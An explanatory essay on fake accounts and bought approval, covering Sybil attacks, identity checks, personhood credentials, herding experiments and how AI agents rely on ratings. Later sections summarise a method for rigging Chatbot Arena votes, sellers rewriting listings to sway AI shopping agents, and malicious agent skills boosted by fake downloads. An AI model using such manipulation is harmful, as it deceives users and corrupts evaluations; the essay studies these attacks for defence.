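Writing style is the weakest of these checks, because neither passing nor failing it proves much. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found signs of AI in 41% of long posts on LinkedIn. Many of those posts presumably came from members who had asked a chatbot for help, so LinkedIn could not treat them all as bots without removing a large part of its real membership. LinkedIn does act against automated comments and profiles, and it reported a significant increase in this enforcement in the first half of 2026, according to *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic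 activity* (Hutchinson, 2026). None of this helps with likes or stars, which contain no writing.

### Faces and documents

Platforms increasingly ask users to show a live face. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines liveness detection as how a system decides whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor rather than to something like a photograph. An international standard, ISO/IEC 30107, sets out how to test such systems against fakes presented to the sensor. Feeding generated video directly into the app, bypassing the camera, is a different kind of attack. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the checks on large platforms resist it.

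An attacker may not need generated video to pass a live face check, because the check proves only that a living person was there when it ran. The operator of fifty accounts can show their own face fifty times, or pay other people to show theirs, and then hand the accounts back to software. A platform can catch the repeated face only by keeping a record of every user's face and comparing each new one with it, and many users would object to that.

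Google says that a selfie video helps confirm that bots did not create or use an account for abuse (*Take, manage & use a selfie video*). In September 2026, it was also prompting people on its home page to record one so that they could sign back in, according to *Google Now Asking For Users' Video Selfies to Verify Their Identities* (Landymore, 2026). Meta launched a selfie-based badge called Facebook Verified in July. *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans* (Smith, 2026) presents the badge as a response to scammers who use generative AI.

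An identity document adds a name and an official photograph. When Meta suspects that an account has been hacked, it may ask for a video selfie or an ID. Its software turns the face into a list of numbers and compares them with the faces in the account's photos, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* This is a sensible way to catch someone who has stolen an account, but it only shows that the face matches the account. An operator who built the account around one face from the start would pass.

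Forged, stolen and borrowed documents can defeat name checks too. The phone network that Europol helped break up offered numbers registered to people in more than 80 countries, according to The Hacker News' *Europol dismantles SIM farm network* (2025). So if a rule requires each number to be registered to a named person, a supplier can look for people whose names it can use.

### Douceur's result

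The problem is older than current AI. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under assumptions he calls extreme and unrealistic. He was writing about networks of computers that store each other's files, but the argument applies to any group of strangers who meet only through messages.

Because members cannot see one another, the only direct test is to make each one use up a limited resource, such as computing power. If the weakest honest member can do only one unit of work in the time allowed, requiring more would shut that member out. A party with $\rho$ times that member's resources can then do enough work to pass as $\lfloor \rho \rfloor$ members ($\rho$ rounded down). The test would limit everyone to one identity only if all had roughly equal resources.

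The platform would also have to test everyone at once. If it tested members one after another, an attacker could reuse the same resources to create an unlimited number of identities. Letting accepted members vouch for others does not help, since a large enough group of fake members can admit as many more as it likes.

Platforms meet neither condition. A CAPTCHA takes a little human attention, but someone running a thousand copies of a capable agent can supply as much attention as a thousand people. Platforms check accounts at different times, when they sign up or come under suspicion, so someone can use the same phone or face again the next day. The blockchain Idena tries to meet the timing condition by having all its members take a test at the same moment. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems around their users, describes this as a Turing test meant to show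 that members are both human and unique. The test still depends on a task that software can't do.

X and Reddit are central authorities and can close any account they like, but they don't know who is behind each account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way for his trusted authority to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to do this by hand or in person, which may be costly. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

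### What a good detector does to real people

No single check settles whether an account belongs to a person, so platforms combine many clues into a detector that flags suspicious accounts. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real people. Its results depend on the base rate, the share of accounts that are fake. The table shows the detector's results on two sites with 100,000 accounts each. In the last two columns, attackers have changed their methods so that the detector catches only 60% of fakes.

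| | 10% fake, 95% caught | 60% fake, 95% caught | 10% fake, 60% caught | 60% fake, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 9,500 | 57,000 | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| Fakes missed | 500 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 1,800 | 800 | 1,800 | 800 |
| People as a share of flagged accounts | 16% | 1.4% | 23% | 2.2% |
| Fakes as a share of accounts left after removal | 0.6% | 7.1% | 4.3% | 38% |

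The site with fewer fakes wrongly bans more people because it has more real users. If it bans every flagged account, it removes about one real person for every five fakes. On the mostly fake site, bans are easier to justify because nearly all flagged accounts are fake, but 7% of the remaining accounts are also fake, even when the detector performs at its stated accuracy.

When attackers adapt, the platform can make the detector stricter, but it may then flag more real people. If the stricter detector catches 95% of fakes but also flags 10% of people, a site with 90,000 people and 10,000 fakes would flag 9,000 people and 9,500 fakes. Almost half of its bans would be mistakes. Frequent scans also increase the number of people wrongly flagged. With a 2% error rate and monthly scans, about 21% of real people would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year if the errors were random. The errors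 probably fall repeatedly on the same unusual users, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but each would be flagged more often.

Attackers can replace the accounts they lose. If an account costs $c$ and the detector catches a share $d$ of fakes, each surviving account costs $c/(1-d)$ on average. At the average US price of 26 cents for a phone code, that is $5.20 when the detector catches 95%, and 65 cents when it catches 60%. Good detection therefore works largely by raising the price of a surviving account, and attackers who find a way around it bring that price down again. In July 2026, X spent 24 hours posting live about its campaign against chatbot spam, and the posts showed both sides adapting (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*).

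### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential uses the option Douceur left open, an authority that gives each person one identity. *Personhood credentials* (2024) defines it as a digital certificate showing that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. The credential can therefore be no more reliable than the issuer's check.

To enrol, a person gives the issuer evidence that they are real and have not enrolled before. *Linking Souls to Humans* (2023) lists possible methods, including scans of the palm, iris or fingerprints and analysis of who is connected to whom. In a common design, the person's phone then creates a secret number $s$, and the issuer signs a credential tied to $s$ without learning it.

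When the person later opens an account with a service called $d$, the phone computes

$$n = H(s, d)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, a calculation that nobody can practically run backwards. The phone sends $n$ with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that shows a statement to be true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that $n$ comes from a secret with a valid signature from the issuer. The service can open one account per $n$, or whatever number it allows. If the same person comes back for a second account, the phone produces the same $n$ and the service refuses. Another service would receive a different number, so the two could not match their records to find out who uses both.

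This approach deals with Sybil accounts far better than the other checks, without telling the service anyone's name. But if a service relies on a single issuer, that issuer can shut a person out by mistake or on purpose, and a corrupt employee could issue thousands of credentials for people who do not exist. Accepting several issuers spreads the risk, but if five issuers keep separate records, one person can collect a credential from each and open five accounts.

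Privacy is also uneven, because the service learns almost nothing about the person while the issuer sees their eye or documents at enrolment. To refuse a second application from the same person, the issuer has to keep a record it can compare with later applicants. Holders have to trust the issuer to guard that record and use it for nothing else.

Some people could not enrol, or could do so only with great trouble. Document-based systems exclude people without papers, and iris-scan systems exclude people who live far from a scanner or refuse to use one. This might be tolerable if a credential only gave its holder a badge, but it becomes serious once a site requires a credential for voting or posting. The people left out would probably not be a random sample of the population.

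A person can also lend their credential to someone else. A valid proof shows that some enrolled person's secret produced it, but not whether that person is using the account. The owner may have rented the credential to a marketing firm, or given it to a software agent to act on their behalf. Owners lose nothing by renting it out for a site they never use, since they didn't want an account there. An issuer could make lending harder by tying the secret to one phone or asking for the owner's face each time, but a willing owner could still show their face, and such frequent checks would annoy everyone else.

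If each account required proof that it belonged to a unique person, a marketing firm that wanted a thousand fake accounts would have to find a thousand people instead of buying a thousand codes. Real people could still sell their likes, as they do now.

### What X and Reddit did in 2026

In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said automated replies undermined the site's value, which lay in giving an "authentic pulse on humanity". Europol traced far more accounts, 49 million, to a single phone-number supplier, although those were spread over many platforms.

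X added its liveness check in October. When X detects bot-like behaviour, the user must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, the iPhone's face and fingerprint locks. X plans to let users wave a hand at the camera instead (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Face ID shows an app only whether the phone recognised its owner, not an image of the face. This protects privacy, but it means X cannot tell whether the same face has approved other accounts on other phones.

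The check makes more sense as a remedy for wrong flags. On the example site where 10% of accounts are fake, the 1,800 people the detector flagged by mistake could clear themselves in a few seconds and keep their accounts. The 500 fakes it missed would never have to take the check. Of the 9,500 it caught, those with no person available to show a face would fail, and these are probably the cheapest and most common kind. As Hutchinson notes, reports suggest that X's bot problem has grown worse since Elon Musk bought the company, and X has itself launched chatbot accounts run by its AI model, Grok.

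Reddit also asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects their accounts, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Otherwise it relies mainly on detection. In July it reported that new AI tools were removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day and had cut users' exposure to spam by 20%, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). The systems also stopped about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026). That is about 80 fake votes for every spam post or comment. Either fake votes are much easier to detect than fake text, or most of the fake activity on Reddit is voting rather than posting.

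These are Reddit's own figures for what it caught, and they don't show how much it missed. Novaknown found upvotes on sale for two cents each and estimated that twenty of them, costing 40 cents, could lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The estimate assumes that all twenty votes survive, which is optimistic now that Reddit removes so many. But a buyer who expected to lose three-quarters of the votes could get the same result by ordering eighty for $1.60.

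Reddit has also begun to restrict access. Earlier in 2026 it limited Old Reddit, a stripped-down version of the site, to logged-in accounts more than six months old. On 29 October its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience" and would test the change in some countries outside the United States (McKay, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*). He gave several reasons, including that most unauthorised copying of Reddit's data happens through logged-out browsing and that logged-in visitors suit the advertising business better. He said Reddit did not need or want to know who its users are in real life.

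A login requirement does much more against scrapers than against fake votes, since voting already requires an account. The six-month rule is closer to a real test, because nobody can make an account age faster. But suppliers sell aged accounts, and anyone who plans ahead can open accounts and wait six months.

### Where checks still work

The cheap checks that platforms apply to everybody can no longer tell them who is a person, but several checks still work if somebody will pay for them. The clearest evidence comes from phone numbers. A verification costs 49 times as much in Japan, which has expensive SIM cards and a photo ID rule, as in the United Kingdom. Dek thinks high SIM prices probably suppress malicious activity. But honest customers pay the higher price too, and a platform that accepts numbers from anywhere gets only the protection of the cheapest country. The benefit is greatest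 on services like WhatsApp and Telegram, which display the number.

Puzzles still work when they are new. Liu and colleagues argue for a steady supply of fresh designs, and Song and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that agents could not yet reliably stand in for people at these checkpoints. But Ding and colleagues' puzzles take 33 seconds each, so a million visitors would spend about 9,200 hours on them, and some 59,000 would fail at the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that a design may stay useful for months, not years.

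Platforms can justify the more expensive checks when an account is worth a lot of money. X, for example, uses an outside company, Au10tix, to check the identity documents of people who want a share of its advertising revenue. Those people have a reason to put up with the trouble, but few visitors would show a passport to press a like button.

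## What a count still tells people and AI systems when part of it is fake

Fake approvals can make a count unreliable long before they outnumber honest ones. Among 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If a promoter adds 25 bought votes for the worse option, four in five votes are still honest, but the better option now needs at least 64 of the 101 honest votes to win, which happens only about 6% of the time.

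The damage from bought votes depends on the honest margin. Voters who are right with probability $p$ give the better option an average lead of $2p-1$ of the honest vote, and bought votes overturn the typical result once they exceed that share. The share is 10% when voters are right 55% of the time and 40% when they are right 70% of the time. At 70%, the majority of the 101 is still right about 94% of the time despite the same 25 bought votes. A larger crowd also helps if the number of bought votes stays the same. With 1,001 voters at 55%, the majority is right 99% of the time despite 25 bought votes, though 200 would almost guarantee the wrong result.

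Anyone who knew how many votes were bought, and for which side, could subtract them. Readers see only the total, so they have to judge how likely it is that somebody bought votes.

### What a high count is worth to a reader

Suppose that one item in five on a site is good. Good items earn 100 approvals and bad ones earn 20, and a share $q$ of the bad ones buy the missing 80. Out of every 100 items, 20 are good and show 100, while $80q$ are bad and also show 100. An item that shows 100 is therefore good with probability

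$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8q}$$

Suppose 20% of items are good, every good item earns approval, and bad items get approval only by buying it. If 5% of the bad items buy approval, an approved item has an 83% chance of being good. That chance falls to 50% if 25% of the bad items buy approval. If they all do, it is 20%, the same as before the reader saw the count, so the reader learns nothing from it.

How much faking a reader can tolerate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the reader loses $L$ times as much from a bad choice as they gain from a good one, an item showing 100 approvals is worth choosing only while $q$, the share of bad items that buy approvals, is below $1/(4L)$. A bad video wastes about as much time as a good one is worth, so $L$ is around 1 and the count is useful until a quarter of bad items buy approvals. For software that might steal passwords, $L$ is higher. If it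 is 10, the count stops being good enough once 2.5% of bad items buy approvals.

Low counts also lose their meaning, because good items need time to earn approval. In the table's second case, half of the good items are new and still have a count of 20.

| Share of bad items that buy | Chance that an item showing 100 is good | Same, if half the good items are new | Chance that an item showing 20 is good, if half the good items are new |
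|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| 5% | 83% | 71% | 12% |
| 25% | 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 25% | 14% | 33% |

When half of the good items are new, the count becomes useless once half of the bad items have paid-for approvals. Beyond that point, a high count is a bad sign because bad items are more likely than good ones to have one. No real site is this simple, but the last row reasonably describes a part of GitHub where most projects with a sudden 100 stars are scams.

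### When faking pays

A seller with a bad item will buy the missing 80 approvals if passing the item off as good is worth more than they cost. At 2023 prices for GitHub stars, 80 would cost €6.40 at €0.08 each, or €64 for longer-lasting ones at €0.80 each.

The gain shrinks as more sellers buy, because readers have less reason to believe the count. Let $C$ be the cost of the 80 approvals and $V$ the amount a seller would earn if every reader took 100 approvals as proof of quality. Suppose also that earnings fall in proportion to the chance that an item showing 100 really is good. Bad sellers then keep buying until that chance falls to $C/V$, or to 20% if all of them buy first. If $V$ is €12.80, the cheap stars ($C$ = €6.40) push the chance down to one half, so a quarter of bad sellers buy. No seller with that $V$ would buy the expensive stars ($C$ = €64). A scam that could earn €640 would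 still be worth the expensive stars even if every other bad seller had bought them.

A higher price for fake approvals keeps out the small cheats first and leaves the people who gain most from deceiving others. This fits the evidence from GitHub, where most fake star campaigns promoted harmful software. No single price makes a platform's counts safe, because the protection depends on how much each seller hopes to earn.

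In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. People usually quote a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Useful software tended to have more stars when developers gained little from them. Once investors and programmers chose by stars, developers had a reason to get them by means other than making useful software.

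Campbell's law comes from Donald Campbell's *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). Under this law, the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. In the reader model, each additional reader who relies on the count raises $V$, so popularity can make a count less accurate. Honest people can distort the activity too, as when a developer spends a week asking for stars instead of improving the software.

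### How early approval attracts more

The reader model assumes that good items always earn 100 approvals, but luck also affects the count, even when every approval is honest. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) showed this with an online music site, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could hear, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

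The researchers split the second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than in the group that chose without counts. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid.

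Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group that saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. So even though nobody had faked anything, a song's chart position in one of these worlds was decent evidence of its quality at the extremes and weak evidence in between. The researchers expect the effect to be stronger in real markets, where there is advertising, critics write reviews, and people talk to each other.

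In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts tested false counts by reversing the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular looked the most popular. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports that for most songs the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, so false counts did more lasting damage to the songs in the middle.

A single fake vote can measurably affect later ratings. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a live news site similar to Reddit. They altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. They randomly assigned each new comment to start with an extra up-vote, a down-vote or no change, according to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. The fake up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the comment's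 final rating by 25% on average.

Comments that started with a fake down-vote attracted more down-votes but also more up-votes, and the net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Readers seem to correct an unfair down-vote but go along with an unfair up-vote. On a site like that, a promoter would do better to buy up-votes for their own post than down-votes for a rival's. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the wider result as path dependence, meaning that a rating depends partly on the order in which votes arrive.

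Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues looked for the same pattern on four other sites in 2014. They gave donations to new projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter, favourable ratings to product reviews on Epinions, awards to Wikipedia editors and signatures to petitions on Change.org. They chose the recipients at random. Small early successes increased the chance of later ones, but larger gifts did not bring proportionately larger results, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). A buyer of fake approval therefore gets most of the effect from the first few purchases.

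The petitions were the weakest case. In the first test, with 200 petitions, planted signatures had no significant effect on how fast people signed. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 nearly identical petitions and a wider range of planted signatures. Petitions with more planted signatures gained more real ones, but the effect was small. Perhaps people who sign a petition already care about its subject and pay less attention to the total.

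Ranking software can strengthen all of these effects. The computer scientist Filippo Menczer describes one mechanism in Nieman Lab's *How "engagement" makes you vulnerable to manipulation and misinformation on social media* (2021). His group studied an algorithm that ranked items by both quality and popularity, and found that giving weight to popularity usually lowered the quality of what people saw. When few people have seen an item, its first likes are mostly noise. The algorithm shows items that happen to get early likes to more people, who give them more likes, and a poor item that gets far enough ahead stays ahead.

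*Hijacking online reviews* (2026) simulates a site with one malicious reviewer, where every other reviewer is unbiased. The average ratings can still become distorted, because the displayed ratings influence which items people go on to review.

### Bought stars that changed nothing

These experiments suggest that 50 bought stars should help a new piece of software. Shen and Sood (2026) tested this in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. They chose 100 packages at random from 622 Python packages that had appeared in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub page. People in the researchers' network starred all 100, and the researchers also bought 50 stars each for 25 of them. Compared with the untouched packages, the typical package gained 19 stars if it had only the network's stars and 69 if it also had bought ones.

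One month later, the typical package given extra stars had no more downloads than the untouched ones, within the margin of error, and the result was the same in four further checks over the following months. The extra stars did not attract real stars either, and developers did not copy the code, report problems or propose changes any more often.

In a second experiment, Shen and Sood inflated download counts instead. They selected 23,916 packages that people had downloaded at least five times from the Python Package Index, where Python programmers get most of their packages. A script then downloaded 4,814 of these, chosen at random, 100 times each. The typical treated package moved 83 downloads ahead of the others in early June 2023 and then stopped gaining on them. Its real downloads grew slightly more slowly than theirs, by about 0.2 a day.

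Shen and Sood offer two explanations. The first is that developers have reason to look beyond the star count, since a bad package can break their software or open it to attack, and they can read the documentation and see how often the code is updated. The second is that many developers know stars are for sale and discount them. The earlier experiment on comments fits the first explanation, since its fake up-votes had no effect on posts about information technology. In the reader model, these developers have a high $L$ and already suspect a high $q$, so a hundred stars do little to persuade them.

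The null results are weaker evidence than they look. Only 25 packages received bought stars, and the researchers kept the numbers modest for ethical reasons, since the package owners had not consented. The larger, sustained campaigns that merchants sell could still have an effect. The download experiment was much bigger, but downloads vary so widely that it could reliably detect only a change of at least 83% in the average. It was far more sensitive for the typical package, where it could have detected an increase of about one download beyond the 100 that the script added. Neither experiment could show whether a single company had installed a malicious package because of its stars, and one such installation would be enough for an attacker.

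Visibility may matter as well. Bought stars can persuade only people already looking at the page, and few people look at week-old packages. The researchers deliberately gave too few stars to put a package on GitHub's trending list. The inflated downloads were even harder to notice, because the Python Package Index does not display download counts on its package pages. On the news site, by contrast, people were already reading the comments when they saw the fake vote, and they could add their own with one click.

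The evidence suggests that a small purchase of fake approval has less effect on decisions people think about than on clicks they make in passing, but it does not show that programmers are immune. The correlation between fake stars and later real stars on GitHub is evidence against this difference, though it is too modest and uncertain to be conclusive.

### Rigged leaderboards

AI developers depend on approval counts too. On Chatbot Arena, a popular site for comparing AI models, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking, and a high place is valuable advertising. It fits each model $a$ with a score $r_a$ so that the chance of $a$ beating $b$ is as close as possible to

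$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

across all the votes so far. This is the Bradley–Terry method, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

An attacker who wants to promote one model first has to recognise it, because the site hides models' names. Software can learn to do this from each model's writing style. The simplest plan is to vote for the chosen model whenever it appears, but with more than 190 models on the site, it appears in only about 1% of comparisons. Moving it up one place this way can take more than 10,000 visits, or more than 20,000 near the top.

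*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more efficient method. Every score depends on all the votes, so a vote between any two models can help a third. If the rival ranked just above the model being promoted comes up, the attacker votes against it. If a model that the rival has often beaten comes up instead, the attacker can vote against that one, which makes the rival's past wins count for less. In simulations on about 1.7 million real past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to move a model up. In one example, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose one place as about 27,000 ordinary votes came in, but 15 places with rigging.

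A few hundred rigged votes, less than 0.06% of 1.7 million, can change the order of a leaderboard because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores, so the votes only have to close a small gap. A large vote total therefore gives little protection to any one position, even though it makes the leaderboard look reliable.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, estimated that altering the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes. This was also a simulation, and it assumed no protection against bots. Min and colleagues point out that it counted only votes in comparisons where the attacker had spotted the chosen model, so each counted vote would take many visits. The Google and university team worked with the site's developers to add defences that the team says make manipulation substantially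 harder, and the developers were also adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Capable agents and account suppliers have since learned to get past these kinds of checks, so the defence probably depends more on spotting unusual voting patterns.

### AI systems that shop

Experiments suggest that AI shopping assistants rely on ratings, review counts and "best seller" labels more than people do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 AI models chose between pairs of similar products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. For 14 of the models, the higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. Among 30 people who each made 50 choices from the same pairs, the effect was 5 points, too small to tell from zero in a group that size.

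Choosing the higher-rated of two similar products is sensible if the ratings are honest. But the models often treated even a small difference as decisive, so a seller wouldn't need to fake much. When an agent was told that its user didn't care much what other customers thought, it gave the ratings far less weight and chose mainly by price. The switch was close to all or nothing, and stating this preference helps only users who know that the ratings might be fake.

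Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, estimated how three models weighed each feature of a listing by randomly varying prices, ratings, review counts and badges in a mock shop with eight products on a page. For a product that the models would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 on its average rating raised that share to 15.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% for GPT-4.1. Doubling the number of reviews let the seller charge 17% to 37% more without losing sales.

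In this model, the effect of added reviews depends on the percentage by which they raise the count. A product with 50 reviews gains as much from 50 fake ones as a product with 5,000 gains from 5,000. Influence is therefore cheapest for small and new sellers, the ones buyers have the least other evidence about.

A seller can also claim that a product is popular without faking any reviews. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such a claim is worth. They showed a model two matched products, added the claim to one, and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the extra price at that point for headphones.

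| Model | "A popular choice" | Chosen by over 1,000 customers | Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 1.3% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.0% | 0.4% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 2.0% | 1.0% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Jev | 0.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.4% |

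For GPT-4o, the third sentence was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. Most marketing phrases had little effect on Jev, a model that outputs a choice directly instead of text, but the strongest claim about popularity still swayed it. The four sentences also differ in wording, so the jump between the second and third may come as much from "best-selling" as from the larger number. The figures come from only six pairs of headphones, and they shifted by several points when the researchers reworded the question. A model whose choices depend little on price would also score high on this measure, even if the sentence had no unusual effect on it.

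The language models in these shopping experiments are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may weigh this evidence more carefully. Still, sellers can practise on the same model that will be buying before they list anything, an advantage they never had with human buyers. Allouah and colleagues had an AI assistant rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying model. In a quarter of their tests, a single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases.

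Some defences try to stop repetition from counting as evidence. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) finds that shopping agents can rank a product higher because it has many reviews, even if those reviews contain no specific information. The paper's defence collects what reviewers said about particular features, so that fifty reviews making the same claim carry much less weight than fifty separate findings. This deals with empty praise, but a language model can also write fifty different, specific and false reviews.

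### AI systems that choose software

Software agents choose code libraries, often with little human checking, and they favour popular ones. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that the Python libraries AI models recommended had a median of 5,471 to 8,528 stars, depending on the model. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites Gu and colleagues, who argue that models overlook less popular libraries that would do the same job.

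Popular libraries appear more often in the code that models learn from, which would produce this pattern even if the models never used star counts. Buying 100 stars would not change what a model had already learned, but it could sway an agent that looks up a project page before installing. Shen and Sood suggest testing this by giving coding agents a choice of packages and varying the stars and downloads shown.

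Marketplaces for agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent a new ability, provide more direct evidence. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites two security companies that saw attackers push malicious skills up the rankings. Automated accounts downloaded the skills in bulk and posted good reviews, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. According to the paper, both people and automated installers prefer highly ranked skills, so a better rank leads directly to more installations. An attacker can also write a skill's description to match the requests an agent is likely to receive, which requires no fake accounts.

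### Votes that select training text

Some developers have also used approval counts to choose what AI models learn from. To train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's score of up-votes minus down-votes. It took that score as a sign that a few people had found the page worth reading. Researchers have also built datasets from Reddit by treating the comment with more votes as the better one, to teach models which of two replies people prefer.

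A threshold of three was a reasonable filter when faking votes had no purpose beyond Reddit itself. In 2026, sellers were charging two cents an up-vote, so three votes cost six cents. Reddit removes many fake votes, but a dataset collected before the removal would still reflect them. AI companies disclose little about how they now choose training text, so it is unclear how many still rely on votes or how much planted text has got through.

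### Where counts are still useful

Counts remain a fair guide where a mistake does little harm and few people gain from faking, as when a reader chooses between two recipes by their ratings. Large gaps between counts are also more trustworthy than small ones, because a cheater has to buy more votes to create them. Fake star campaigns on GitHub rarely reached the trending list, so a programmer should be more suspicious of a project with 60 stars than of one with 60,000.

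Comparing two counts can help when they measure different things. *ADK Arena* (2026) compared toolkits for building AI agents by stars and by monthly downloads. Anthropic's toolkit had only 3,300 stars but 103.8 million downloads, the second most. Microsoft's AutoGen had 57,500 stars, the third most, but ranked 13th in downloads with 1.4 million. Neither gap suggests fraud, since other software installs Anthropic's toolkit automatically, and AutoGen's user base split when some of its developers started a separate version. Still, the comparison shows how poorly stars measure use, and a project with many stars and hardly any downloads is worth checking. Download counts are no safer on their own, since Shen and Sood's script added 100 downloads to each of thousands of packages in under a week.

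The history behind a count is more informative than the total. Every account that Shen and Sood's merchant used to deliver stars was about three weeks old, which anyone could have checked. They suggest that GitHub show how quickly a project gained its stars, how old the accounts are and how many of them belong to people who write code. A merchant could use older accounts and deliver more slowly, but that would cost more.

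### What hiding counts achieves

Several platforms have hidden some of their counts. YouTube removed public dislike counts in 2021, Instagram and Facebook introduced an option to hide likes the same year, and X made users' likes private in 2024 (Muir, 2026, *It's impossible to tell what's popular any more*). YouTube said an earlier trial had reduced coordinated attacks on creators through the dislike button.

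The experiments suggest that hiding a count can make the votes behind it more informative. People on the music site who couldn't see download counts produced more consistent results than those who could. In a game by Menczer's group that imitates a news feed, players were more likely to share articles from unreliable sources, and less likely to flag them, when they saw that many others had engaged with the articles. A site can get some of this benefit by hiding counts only temporarily. Reddit lets moderators hide a comment's score at first, so early voters have to judge the comment for themselves.

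Hiding a count removes part of the reason to fake it, since nobody can show off a number that others can't see. But if the platform still uses the hidden count to decide what people see, a buyer of fake likes still gets a better position, and readers lose a clue that might have made them suspicious.

Outsiders also lose the ability to check the counts. Muir complains that X now charges tens of thousands of dollars a month for data that researchers once collected freely, and that in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists used to see what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Unless a platform publishes its approval records, as GitHub does, only the company can find out how much of its approval is fake, and it may have little reason to publish the answer.

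## Weighing approval by a network of trusted accounts

A platform that cannot remove every fake account can still keep most fake approval from counting if it weights each account's approval by who trusts that account. New accounts that nobody trusts then add nothing, even if someone opens a thousand of them. When Digg relaunched in May 2026, it used a simple version of this idea to choose the 1,000 people it follows.

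A *trust network* is a graph whose links are statements or acts of trust between accounts, such as follows, friendships or payments. An *attack edge* is a link from an honest account to an account that an attacker controls. Attackers can create as many links as they like among their own accounts, but they get an attack edge only if an honest person helps them or makes a mistake. The methods below try to make an attacker's influence depend on the number of attack edges instead of the number of accounts the attacker controls.

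### Trust as a random walk

PageRank, which Google's founders developed in the 1990s to rank web pages, is the starting point for most of these methods. Applied to accounts, it imagines a walker who moves from account to account by picking one of the current account's links at random. Now and then the walker gives up and restarts at a random account. An account's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

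$$r(v) = \frac{\alpha}{n} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{k(u)}$$

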